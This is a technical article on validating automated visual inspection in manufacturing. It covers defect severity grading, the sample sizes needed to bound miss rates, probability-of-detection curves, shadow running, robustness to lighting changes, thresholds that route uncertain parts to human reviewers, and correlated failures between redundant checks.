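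Deming's rule assumes that this case does not arise. In *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (1985), Papadakis stresses that the rule assumes the process is monitored continuously with control charts, and that no batch made while it was out of control reaches the inspection station. For the same reason, SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means checking often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part. In several of the factory examples Papadakis analyses, they had not managed this after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

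### Grading consequences without a price

Industry mostly sorts defects into grades rather than pricing each defect that escapes inspection. In US military purchasing, the product specification *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)* defines a critical characteristic as one whose failure to meet requirements is likely to create hazardous or unsafe conditions for people who use or maintain the product. *MIL-STD-1916*, a general standard for accepting products, defines a major characteristic as one that must be met to avoid failure or a material loss of usability. All other characteristics are minor. A crack in a caliper would be critical, a leaking cap major and a slightly crooked logo minor.

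A defect's grade determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must inspect for it. For minor and major defects, manufacturers usually inspect a sample from each lot. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the newest edition of the international standard for such sampling, indexes its plans by an acceptance quality limit. A plan with a limit of 1% may still pass half of the lots that are 10% defective, and Baudin warns that many people mistake the limit for the worst quality a plan will let through. That may be tolerable for crooked logos but not for cracked calipers, and ISO has separate provisions for critical nonconformities.

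Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to plan for failures before production starts, grades consequences more finely. A team lists the ways a part can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. In car manufacturing, the top severity ratings cover safety and breaches of regulations. Better inspection can improve the detection rating, but it leaves severity unchanged, because a cracked caliper that inspection misses is just as dangerous.

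Teams traditionally multiplied ratings for severity, occurrence and detection to decide what to fix first, which can go wrong in much the same way as the money rule. A cracked caliper rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 60, while a crooked logo rated 3, 6 and 5 scores 90 and would be fixed first. The joint 2019 handbook from the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also rates the consequence of a wrong decision separately, and considers it alongside the model's influence on that decision.

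A high grade does not automatically require human inspection. For critical characteristics, *MIL-STD-1916* requires automated screening of every unit or a fail-safe manufacturing operation, unless the contract or product specification provides otherwise. The contractor must also verify the screening by sampling at level VII, the standard's most demanding verification level. The US Department of Defense issued the standard in 1996, so its drafters were more likely thinking of gauges and fixed test equipment than of trained models. The standard also covers screening failures. If anyone finds a single critical defect at any phase of production, the contractor must hold back the defective units, identify and correct the cause, and screen every available unit.

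## How much test evidence is needed before review is removed?

The caliper calculations so far assume the miss rate is known to be 1%. A real plant has to work out how high the miss rate could be from test results alone.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether review can be removed, even in a test where half the parts are defective and a model can't score well by calling everything good. *Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) compared models that classify products using a few reference pictures. On images of 3D-printed plastic, a commercial model named Jev got 75% of the images right but found only 60% of the defects. An older model, CLIP, got 71.5% right and found 82% of the defects. Jev was more accurate because it rejected fewer good parts, so choosing by accuracy would mean picking the model that missed more than twice as many defects.

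The plant should look at the detection rate, but a test can overstate it. In the same study, a model named Clef-Flash caught all 50 car assemblies with a missing pipe staple. A model that misses one defect in 20 would also catch all 50 about 8% of the time. The lower confidence bound is a safer figure. It is the lowest detection rate still reasonably compatible with the test result. For 50 out of 50, the bound at 95% confidence is 94.2%, so the true miss rate could be almost 6%. Bosch's perfect result on 104 defective needles gives a bound of 97.2%.

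### The zero-miss test

Suppose a plant wants to show that its machine detects at least a share $R$ of defective parts. If the true rate were exactly $R$, and each part had the same independent chance of detection, the machine would catch all $n$ parts in a test with probability $R^n$. The plant makes $n$ large enough that such a lucky run has a probability of at most $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence it wants. Solving $R^n = 1-C$ gives

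$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

rounded up to a whole part. At 95% confidence, $n$ is roughly three divided by the miss rate. The table also shows how many parts the plant needs if it allows one miss.

| Detection rate to show | Defective parts, no misses | Defective parts, one miss allowed | Production days for the zero-miss test: calipers | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 15 | less than 1 |
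| 95% | 59 | 93 | 30 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 150 | less than 1 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 1,500 | 6 |

Fifteen hundred days is about four years if the caliper factory runs every day, or six years at 250 working days a year. By then the factory may well have changed the caliper or the camera. The cap line, where the least is at stake, provides evidence fastest because it makes 500 defective caps a day.

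The right target miss rate depends on the process the machine would replace. If the machine misses 1% of defective calipers and a reviewer catches 70% of those, only 0.3% get past both. To show that the machine alone does as well, the factory would need to test it on 998 defective calipers without a miss, and collecting that many would take about 500 days of production.

Even a machine that detects 99.9% of defects passes the 299-part test only about three times in four. A machine must miss no more than about 1 in 2,800 defects to pass nine times in ten. The plant can allow a miss and use more parts, but it has to decide this before the test. Otherwise it may keep testing until the machine passes by luck. A machine that detects just under 99% of defects has a 5% chance of passing each test, and a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 tests.

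### Many defects, little evidence

The formula assumes that each defective part is a separate trial. If a damaged mould leaves the same notch in 400 of a day's 500 defective caps, a machine that catches one of the notched caps will probably catch them all. Those 400 caps then count as about one trial, so the day's total is closer to 101 trials than 500.

Photographing each specimen repeatedly inflates the count even faster. The dataset in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) has 120 images of each specimen, taken from different angles under ten lighting conditions. Three specimens would supply more than 299 images, but these would provide much more evidence about the effects of lighting than about the variety of defects.

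Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If $n$ results come in groups of $k$ similar cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent results. When $\rho$ is 1, each group counts once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested AI models on simple questions in groups of four close variants. For the 12 best models they found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20, so four variants were worth between 2.5 and 3.1 independent questions. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups, and a plant can do the same with parts from one mould or batch. The correction grows quickly with the size of the group: at a correlation of 0.2, 50 caps from the same mould are worth fewer than five. The cap factory should therefore collect its defects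 over weeks, from different moulds and batches of plastic.

### ASTM's method

The standards organisation ASTM explains how to build a sufficiently varied test in its *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021). The guide covers software that helps a person read X-ray images. ASTM does not intend it for systems that run without human review, and warns that those may need additional tests or controls. A plant that wants to remove the reviewer should treat the guide as a minimum.

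The plant first measures its existing inspection as a baseline. It then uses a table to look up how many defects the test needs, based on the detection rate it expects and the gap it will tolerate between the measured rate and the lower bound on the true rate. At an expected rate of 90%, the test needs 202 defects for a gap of five percentage points and 3,786 for a gap of one point. In ASTM's worked example, software that finds 90.5% of 250 defects has a lower bound of 85.5%.

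The highest expected detection rate in the table is 97%, for which 1,484 defects are enough to show a rate of about 96%. The zero-miss formula requires only 74 defects to show 96%, but a machine with a true rate of 97% would detect all 74 only about one time in ten. ASTM's larger samples allow for the misses such a machine will make.

Next, experts in the manufacturing process, the X-ray equipment and the software list the conditions that could cause a wrong result. This is failure mode and effects analysis again, applied to the inspection instead of the product. In ASTM's example, the software must find pores and foreign material down to 0.020 inches (about 0.5 mm). The test set must then cover the listed conditions, for example with ten flaws of each type close to that size and 20 within 0.010 inches of the part's edge.

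A designed experiment then combines the conditions systematically. ASTM's example has two flaw sizes, two levels of contrast, two positions in the image, two positions on the part and three kinds of background, which makes 48 combinations for each type of flaw. A caliper factory might vary crack length, contrast, position and surface finish. If there are no production images of a combination, ASTM accepts carefully simulated ones.

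Such an experiment is better at finding blind spots than at measuring detection rates. Even if the machine misses nothing in 48 images, the lower bound on its detection rate is only 94%. A machine that misses every small, faint flaw at both the part's edge and the image border would fail in three of the 48 combinations and still score 94%. The plant therefore needs to check which combinations failed as well as how many.

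ASTM also separates training data from qualification data, because results on images that engineers used for training are biased. If a test result leads them to change the software, the images behind that change move to the training set and new ones are needed. For the calipers, one failed attempt could therefore mean months of waiting for new defects. Annex 22, the AI annex to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, also requires independent test data. Under ASTM's rules, the software's parameters must stay fixed after qualification, so a system that keeps learning has to be frozen first.

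### Probability of detection

A single detection rate combines results for hairline cracks and wide ones. In non-destructive testing, engineers usually plot the probability of detection (POD) against flaw size. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) describes two kinds of data for drawing this curve. Hit/miss data record only whether the inspection found each flaw of known size. Signal data record how strongly the system responded to each flaw, and a flaw counts as found if the signal exceeds a threshold.

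A common curve for hit/miss data is

$$\text{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1\ln a)}}$$

where $a$ is the flaw size and the test results determine $b_0$ and $b_1$. Suppose a caliper system finds half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks. On this curve, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of detection by nine, so the system should find 98.8% of 4 mm cracks. Engineers usually summarise the curve by $a_{90/95}$, which *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) explains as the smallest crack the system can find with 90% probability, at 95% confidence.

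This approach can need fewer samples because every crack helps estimate the same curve. Testing five crack sizes separately for a 90% detection rate would take 29 cracks of each size, or 145 in total. MIL-HDBK-1823A, the US military handbook on the method, recommends at least 60 flaws for hit/miss data and 40 for signal data.

The saving depends on the assumption that one property, usually size, largely determines whether the system finds a flaw. According to ASTM's guide, the plain detection rate is more robust when there are several types of defect, or when something other than size strongly affects the result. Both are likely with a camera and a trained model. If glare hides one crack in 30 regardless of length, the detection rate can't exceed 97%, yet the curve above climbs towards 100%. Size may mean very little for caps with a missing liner or a crooked print.

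To calculate the miss rate from a POD curve, a plant also needs to know how common each defect size is on its line. If 1, 2 and 4 mm cracks were equally common, the caliper system above would miss about 20% of them, even though it finds nearly 99% of the 4 mm cracks. Whether that matters depends on how long a crack must be to endanger the driver.

### Made defects and doubtful labels

The caliper factory could shorten its 150-day wait by generating pictures of defects. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues used an image generator to produce 500 pictures of each of three printing defects on shavers, working from only 10 or 30 real examples of each. They used the generated pictures for training and kept real ones for the test. This is safer than testing on generated pictures, but it left them with a tiny test set. Their classifier told fingerprints from smudges perfectly on 16 pictures, a result the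 team treats with caution. By the zero-miss formula, this result demonstrates an accuracy of only 83%. When they added the third type of defect, the best version got 20 of 24 pictures right.

Generated pictures are weak test evidence because testing on 500 variations of ten fingerprints shows little about how well the machine will find an eleventh. Physical copies can be unrepresentative too. A notch machined into a caliper is real metal damage, but it may be wider and cleaner than a natural crack, and so easier to find. Fan, Bai and colleagues simulate the physics of X-ray imaging in *Automated Defect Detection in Aerospace Radiography* to create training examples, which may be more realistic. A plant that tests with artificial defects should also include enough natural ones to see whether the machine finds both equally often. *ISP-AD*, a screen-printing dataset, contains both kinds and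 would allow that comparison.

When a test uses natural defects, some parts may be mislabeled. Suppose three of the 299 "defective" calipers are actually good. A perfect machine would accept them and appear to fail the test. The opposite error is harder to notice, because if an inspector passed a cracked caliper and the machine passes it too, the test records a correct accept. Taking test defects from the existing inspection's rejects creates the same bias, since that sample contains only defects that the inspection already catches. For a safety-critical part, it is worth cutting open or CT-scanning a random sample of the accepted parts.

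The test should also include parts on which experts disagree. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 groups of questions after an audit for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults. Leaving out ambiguous questions is reasonable for a benchmark, but a factory's inspection system will still have to judge borderline parts.

### Shadow running

Even a careful test set comes from past production. Shadow running, in which people's decisions still count, tests the machine on the live line. The inspectors should not see its verdicts. If an independent examination then settles every caliper that either of them rejected, 150 days might produce these counts of defective parts, assuming that people find 85% and the machine 99%:

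| | Person rejects | Person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rejects | 252 | 45 |
| Machine accepts | 3 | unknown |

The inspectors found 255 defective calipers, and the machine missed three of them. That is a detection rate of 98.8%, with a lower confidence bound of about 97%. Five months of shadow running would not be enough to demonstrate a 99% detection rate, even for a machine that achieves it. The 45 calipers that only the machine rejected can't count as further evidence of its detection rate, since they are in the table only because the machine found them.

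The plant can estimate how many defective calipers the person and the machine both missed by using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish from two catches. If the person and the machine err independently, the total number of defective calipers is about $297 \times 255 / 252$, or 300, which leaves almost none that both missed. But the table would look the same if glare had hidden another 20 cracks from both. The plant should therefore add challenge parts to the shadow run and examine some of the calipers that both accepted.

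Shadow running adds exposure to dirty lenses, new suppliers and night shifts. It counts as evidence only for the model that ran, so if engineers retrain the model in the fourth month, they have to start collecting evidence again. It also covers only the conditions that occurred during the run, so the plant will still need monitoring afterwards.

### Changed lighting

Published benchmarks can help identify which conditions to include in these tests. On older collections of inspection images, the leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder collection, with eight products, more than 8,000 images and changes in lighting. On this collection, leading methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they mark the defective area.

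*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports results on it as F1 scores, which combine the share of defective pixels a method finds with the share of the pixels it marks that are defective. The paper's own method had the best average, at 57.4% under the lighting used in training and 54.4% under mixed lighting, but its score on metal cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. The average for EfficientAD, the detector in the Philips shaver design, fell from 15.4% to 8.0%.

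A machine that marks only half of a scratch may still reject the part, so pixel scores can make inspection look worse than it is. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results for whole images using AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random defective image higher than a random good one. One change of lighting lowered AUROC by 1.7 and 5.1 percentage points for two versions of a model, while overexposure slightly raised it for both. The individual figures are noisy because there were only 4 to 12 good images per product and condition.

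AUROC can also hide a serious failure, because it measures only how well a model ranks defective parts above good ones and doesn't depend on the threshold. If dimmer light lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but defective parts may fall below a fixed threshold and be missed. In Megahed and Chen's tests on metal pans, where the lighting did not change, CLIP had an AUROC of 99.9% but found only 28% of the defects at the threshold in use. A plant should therefore test under changed lighting with the threshold it will use in production.

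Changes in background, lighting and viewpoint can also lower a model's scores. *SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore, a widely used method, scores 99.1% on MVTec's first dataset but 71.0% on one with these changes, though the two datasets also differ in difficulty. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by replacing only the backgrounds in the first dataset. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed, so the best model on a benchmark may not be the best one for a particular production line.

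### General vision-language models as inspectors

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could inspect a new product with little or no training. In *Global Logic and Local Search*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models whether products were good or defective. Google's Gemini-3 was right 85.7% of the time on one dataset and 76.4% on another. A much smaller model scored 96.5% and 88.2% when the team gave it a picture of a good part and software that selected close-ups. Overall benchmark scores can hide weakness on this question. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports that its model averaged 82.4% across seven kinds of question but scored 73.9% on telling good products from defective ones. These figures are all accuracies, so they don't give miss rates.

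The wording of the question can also change a model's verdict. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that can run on factory hardware. One model correctly described exposed copper wires when asked neutrally whether a cable had any defects, but reported none when asked to confirm that there were no major defects. A plant that uses such a model has to keep both the model and the question unchanged, and qualify them together.

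Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently newer, far more capable models answer 544 questions about everyday tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions or miscounted objects. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

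Individual human raters working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original versions of these questions right. The questions came from a set on which earlier models did poorly, so the percentages don't apply to a factory.

A plant can send each challenge part past the camera several times, slightly turned or shifted, and record how often the machine rejects it. These repeats still count as one part in the sample-size formula, but they can show that the machine catches a defect only some of the time. If it rejects a cracked caliper nine times out of ten, a single successful test would not reveal the 10% chance that the same caliper gets through on the line, where it passes the camera only once.

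## Which parts should the machine decline to decide?

A cracked caliper that the machine rejects nine times out of ten probably scores close to the threshold. A machine with a single threshold still has to accept or reject it after one pass, but a machine with two thresholds can leave it undecided and send it to a person or another test. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. Here, "reject" means that the model declines to answer, not that the part is scrapped. The idea goes back to at least 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021).

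### Two thresholds, three outputs

The model scores how likely each part is to be defective. Under the scheme Muric and Minton analyse, the machine accepts parts that score below a lower threshold, rejects those above an upper one, and leaves the rest undecided. Moving the thresholds apart reduces coverage, the share of parts the machine decides by itself, and usually also reduces the error rate on those parts.

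*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured this trade-off on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The model got about 6.5% wrong when it had to classify every photograph. When it declined 4% of them, it got 4.9% of the rest wrong. Declining 15% reduced that error rate to 1.5%, and declining 21% reduced it to 0.9%.

Declining only helps if the model's mistakes have lower confidence scores than its correct answers, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on audit questions about patient records. Two were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. A plant choosing between two inspection models should therefore compare them at the share of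 parts it plans to let the model decide.

### When declining is cheaper than deciding

Under the engineer C. K. Chow's classic rule, if every error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of $c$, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the model decides only if the probability of a defect is below 20% or above 80%. If $c$ is above 0.5, the model should never decline, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

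In a factory the two errors have different costs. Let $p$ now be the probability that a particular part is defective. As before, $L$ is the loss from an escape, $V$ the value of a good part, $c$ the cost of a review in dollars and $h$ the reviewer's miss rate. If the reviewer never rejects a good part, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | $pL$ |
| Reject | $(1-p)V$ |
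| Send to a reviewer | $c + phL$ |

The plant should choose the action with the lowest expected cost for each part. Suppose a defective caliper that passes inspection costs $1 million on average, a good one is worth $60, a review costs $2 and the reviewer misses 30% of defects. The machine should accept a caliper if its probability of a defect is below 1 in 350,000, reject it if the probability is above about 1 in 5,200, and send it to the reviewer if the probability is in between. If the reviewer were perfect, the upper limit would rise to 97%, and almost every suspicious caliper would be worth reviewing. A plant whose reviewers miss many defects should therefore scrap more of its doubtful calipers.

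The cost of a review also matters when comparing models. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of power-line inspection by drone, points out that if declining carries no penalty, a model can keep lowering its apparent risk by declining more often.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Errors in the probabilities don't matter, though, if the estimates still put each part on the correct side of each limit. That helps when the limits are 20% and 80%, but to confirm that a group of calipers has a defect rate below 1 in 350,000, the plant would have to examine more than a million of them without finding a defect. For safety-critical parts, it is more practical to set the threshold by testing how many known defects get past it.

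### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a trained model and a calibration set, which consists of examples whose correct answers are known. It then searches for the lowest confidence threshold that meets a target error rate:

1. Sort the calibration examples by the model's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and count the errors among the examples above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
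4. If this bound is below the target, try a lower threshold so that the model decides more. Otherwise, try a higher one.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 rounds. Each round is another chance to pass by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence in every round than a single test would need. In the experiment with photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 1% at about 78% coverage.

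For inspection, the plant needs a limit on the miss rate rather than this guarantee, because a machine that accepted every caliper would easily meet the 1% target.

Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, can provide one. Suppose the plant has $n$ defective calibration parts, and the machine would accept $k$ of them at a given threshold. To keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$, the plant uses the loosest threshold for which

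$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For a limit of 1%, conformal risk control needs 99 defective parts with none accepted, or 299 with at most two accepted. The zero-miss test in the previous section required 299 with none accepted. Conformal risk control needs less evidence because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the plant might have collected. If many plants each calibrated with 99 defective parts, about 37% would have a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% would have one above 3%. A plant that can't accept that chance for its calipers should test the chosen threshold on new defective parts.

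The guaranteed miss rate covers all defects together, so the machine can meet it while often missing one type. If hairline cracks make up 5% of all defects, the machine could miss a fifth of them and stay within the 1% limit, provided it caught everything else.

Both methods assume that future parts resemble the calibration parts. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) states informally that, for medical scans, the calibration data must be a representative sample for the new scan. In a factory, a worn tool or a new alloy can break this assumption without changing the calculated guarantee.

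### What declining achieved in recent studies

In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (October 2026) gave a model an extra output for declining to classify a report. They tested it on 266,170 medical device reports from an FDA database. The model used only the text of each report, with no images of parts, to classify the outcome as a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death. Declining about 10% of reports raised accuracy on the rest from 94.68% to 97.23%, which cut the error rate by 48%.

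If the versions with and without the extra output make similar mistakes, nearly three-quarters of the declined reports would have been classified correctly, so most of the reviewers' work would change nothing. The gain may also be smaller in practice because the database contains near-duplicate reports of the same event, and the random split may have put some in both the training and test data. The team also simulated soldering faults using six process measurements, such as temperature and humidity. Declining just under 10% of cases cut errors by 63% when the fault types were easy to separate, but by 19% when they overlapped more.

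*RobustDefect-LLM*, an August 2026 study of steel surfaces, used a very cautious threshold that sent 237 of 270 test images (87.78%) to people. The machine classified the other 33 correctly, but by the zero-miss formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate on such images is below about 9%.

The threshold of 0.90 was probably much stricter than necessary. The model made only two errors on the whole test set, both on images that scored below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have sent 14 images to people and left 256 for the machine, which classified all of them correctly. Because this threshold was chosen after seeing the test results, a new test would have to confirm it before the error rate could be bounded at about 1.2%. Every image in the dataset shows a defect, so the study didn't test how often the system would pass a defective part as good. Its "accept" output means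 that the model found a scratch, which the prototype treats as a minor defect.

A semiconductor study from September 2026, *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026), had far higher coverage. Its system classifies maps that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed their tests. A ring of failed chips, for example, suggests a different cause from a scratch. The system gives a single diagnosis if its confidence is at least 0.95. Below that, it suggests two patterns if they have similar shapes, and otherwise sends the wafer for full review.

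| Output | Share of wafers | Model's first choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic diagnosis | 94.2% | 99.75% |
| Two suggested patterns | 1.9% | 77.1% |
| Full review | 3.8% | 74.1% |

The two lower rows make up less than 6% of the wafers but contain roughly 86% of the model's errors. When the system suggested two patterns, the correct one was among them 95.2% of the time, so an engineer would usually have only two patterns to compare. About 85% of the test wafers had no defect pattern, which makes high overall accuracy easier to reach. Chu and Chung leave previously unseen patterns for future work.

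### Defects the model has never seen

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a machine to decline to decide. A case can be ambiguous, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer, such as when a mark could be a shallow crack or a harmless scratch. A case can also be novel, meaning that the part is unlike anything in the training data. The machine's confidence score is often low in ambiguous cases, but it may not be low for a novel part.

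A typical classifier divides 100% confidence among the classes it was trained on. Suppose engineers trained the caliper model on good parts, cracks and pores, and then a broken drill leaves a caliper missing a bolt hole. The caliper has no crack or pore, so the model may classify it as good with 99.9% confidence. Widening the undecided range would not help, because the score is far outside that range.

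Yang and Wang (2026), in *SafeRestore*, measured how badly a threshold can fail in this way. They worked with electron-microscope images of semiconductors, which software can enlarge or sharpen before a defect detector examines them. Because this processing can hide a defect, a gate either passes each image on automatically or sends it to a person. Yang and Wang set the gate's threshold on one group of images and tested it on another. They counted lost defects only among defective images, and considered a defect lost if the detector found less than a quarter of its marked area. In the one training run of five that met both error limits, 14 of the 158 defects that passed the gate were lost in the processed images.

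The researchers had kept three classes of defect shape out of all this work. When they applied the gates to 67 images of these shapes, between 33% and 55% passed, depending on the training run, and 81 to 90% of those lost their defect. Yet the gate from the successful run sent 126 of the 128 most heavily blurred and noisy test images to review. The training data had included blur and noise but not the new shapes.

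Novelty detection is meant to close this gap by measuring how far a part is from the training data. A plant can add it to an existing classifier as a separate filter that runs first. In inspection, this filter is usually an anomaly detector trained only on good parts, like the one on the pharmaceutical vial line. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because nobody can list every type of defect in advance.

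The results are still limited. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested methods on 3D data of small fasteners such as lock nuts and circlips. Earlier methods reached an AUROC of roughly 50 to 71%, where 50% is no better than guessing, and the paper's own method reached about 78 to 91%. Even with an AUROC of 90%, a detector has to flag about 30% of good parts to catch 90% of defective ones, if the scores of good and defective parts follow bell curves of equal width. In the caliper factory, that would be about 600 good calipers a day.

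New defects are hardest to detect when they look like something familiar. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that its uncertainty score may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes, so it adds a second detection stage. A plant can test its own system by leaving one type of defect out of the training data and counting how many parts with that defect the machine accepts. Repeating this for each type gives a rough idea of what will happen when a new defect appears.

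### What happens to undecided parts

Some of the parts that were hardest for the machine will be hard for people too, although Muric and Minton assume that the reviewer is always right. Challenge parts for these reviewers should therefore come from the undecided range. If a blurred picture was the problem, the reviewer should examine the part itself or take a new picture. Reviewers have more reason to stay alert than when they check accepted parts, because defects are much more common among undecided ones.

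Suppose the machine leaves 2% of calipers undecided, or 40 a day. At 200 seconds each, reviewing them takes just over two hours. If a lamp dims and the undecided share jumps to 30%, the reviewer has 600 calipers to check, which would take 33 hours. The reviewer can hurry, or the plant can narrow the undecided range until the queue is manageable, but either choice lets more defects through when the machine is least reliable.

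Muric and Minton's method sets the thresholds to fit a fixed number of reviews. This is sensible for planning but dangerous if software readjusts the thresholds every hour to stay within that number. It is safer to fix the thresholds, stop the line when the queue reaches a set length and reject any part that nobody reviews in time. On a line as fast as the vial line, undecided products also need their own exit, where they can wait for a person.

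The plant could also scrap every undecided part. This is the obvious choice for the caps, which are worth less than the cost of a review. Scrapping the calipers costs about $2,400 a day, against $80 for reviewing them, but reviewing them costs more once escapes are included. If each escape costs $1 million and the reviewer misses 30% of defects, each review has an expected cost of about $3,000, compared with $60 for scrapping the caliper. Review would be cheaper only if the reviewer missed fewer than about 1 in 170 defects.

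Scrapping every undecided part makes "undecided" the same as "reject" and removes the person from the decision. The plant should still have someone examine a sample of the scrapped parts, because a new type of defect may show up there first.

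## Can a second machine or test replace the reviewer?

Scrapping undecided parts doesn't remove the defective parts that a machine accepts with high confidence. A person checking accepted parts would catch some of these. A second machine or a different kind of test might also catch them, without fatigue affecting its results, but it may miss the same defects as the first machine.

### How shared misses undo redundancy

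Suppose two checks each miss 2% of defective parts. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.04% of defective parts (0.02 × 0.02), or 1 in 2,500.

Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a dim lamp that hides the defect from both. With a miss rate of $m$ for each check and a shared fraction $\beta$, the two together miss about

$$\beta m + \big((1-\beta)\,m\big)^2$$

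Shared misses account for 0.4% and coincidental misses for only 0.03%. The total is about 0.43%, ten times the rate with independent checks. A third check with the same weakness would lower the total only to 0.40%, while halving the shared fraction would lower it to 0.23%.

The reviewers in the earlier caliper example caught 70% of the defects that the machine accepted. A second check must do the same to match them, and its miss rate on defects in general matters much less. If the machine misses 1% of defects, adding an independent sensor that misses a quarter of all defects lowers the combined miss rate to 0.25%. Adding a model that misses only 1%, but shares half of those misses with the machine, lowers it only to 0.5%.

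### Which verdict wins

The plant also has to decide what to do when the checks disagree. In this table, each check misses 2% of defects and rejects 0.5% of good parts, and the false rejects are independent.

| Rule | Miss rate, independent checks | Miss rate, a fifth of misses shared | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reject if either check rejects | 0.04% | 0.43% | 1.0% |
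| Reject only if both reject | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.0025% |
| Majority of three checks | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.0075% |

Rejecting a part when either check rejects it lowers escapes but nearly doubles false rejects. In the caliper factory, this would scrap about 500 more good calipers over 50 days, worth $30,000, compared with $200,000 for having people review the accepted calipers. If the second machine caught 70% of the first one's misses, the extra scrap would be worthwhile if an escape cost more than about $43,000, not counting the equipment. For the caps, the extra scrap would cost $10 a day and prevent 3.5 escapes a day, or about $3 per escape prevented. A second machine could therefore make sense for caps, even though human review is far too expensive.

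Requiring both checks to reject a part lets more defective parts through than using one check alone. A plant can adopt this rule without noticing, by running rejected parts through the machine again and shipping those that pass. A cracked caliper that the machine rejects nine times out of ten has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three runs, if the runs are independent.

A plant can also send a person the parts on which the two checks disagree. That would mean about 20 calipers a day, but the person would never see a defect that both checks miss.

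### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and comparing the outputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each one on a million random test cases.

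Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed, and on two of those, eight did. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases with more than one failure. Roughly half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

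Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder than others. That alone is enough to make two machines' misses overlap more than they would by chance, even if the machines have no fault in common. Suppose 10% of defects are hard to see, and each of two inspection machines misses 20% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each then misses 2% of all defects. Even if they err independently on the hard defects, both miss 4% of them, which is 0.4% of all defects. This is ten times the 0.04% expected if their misses were independent across all defects.

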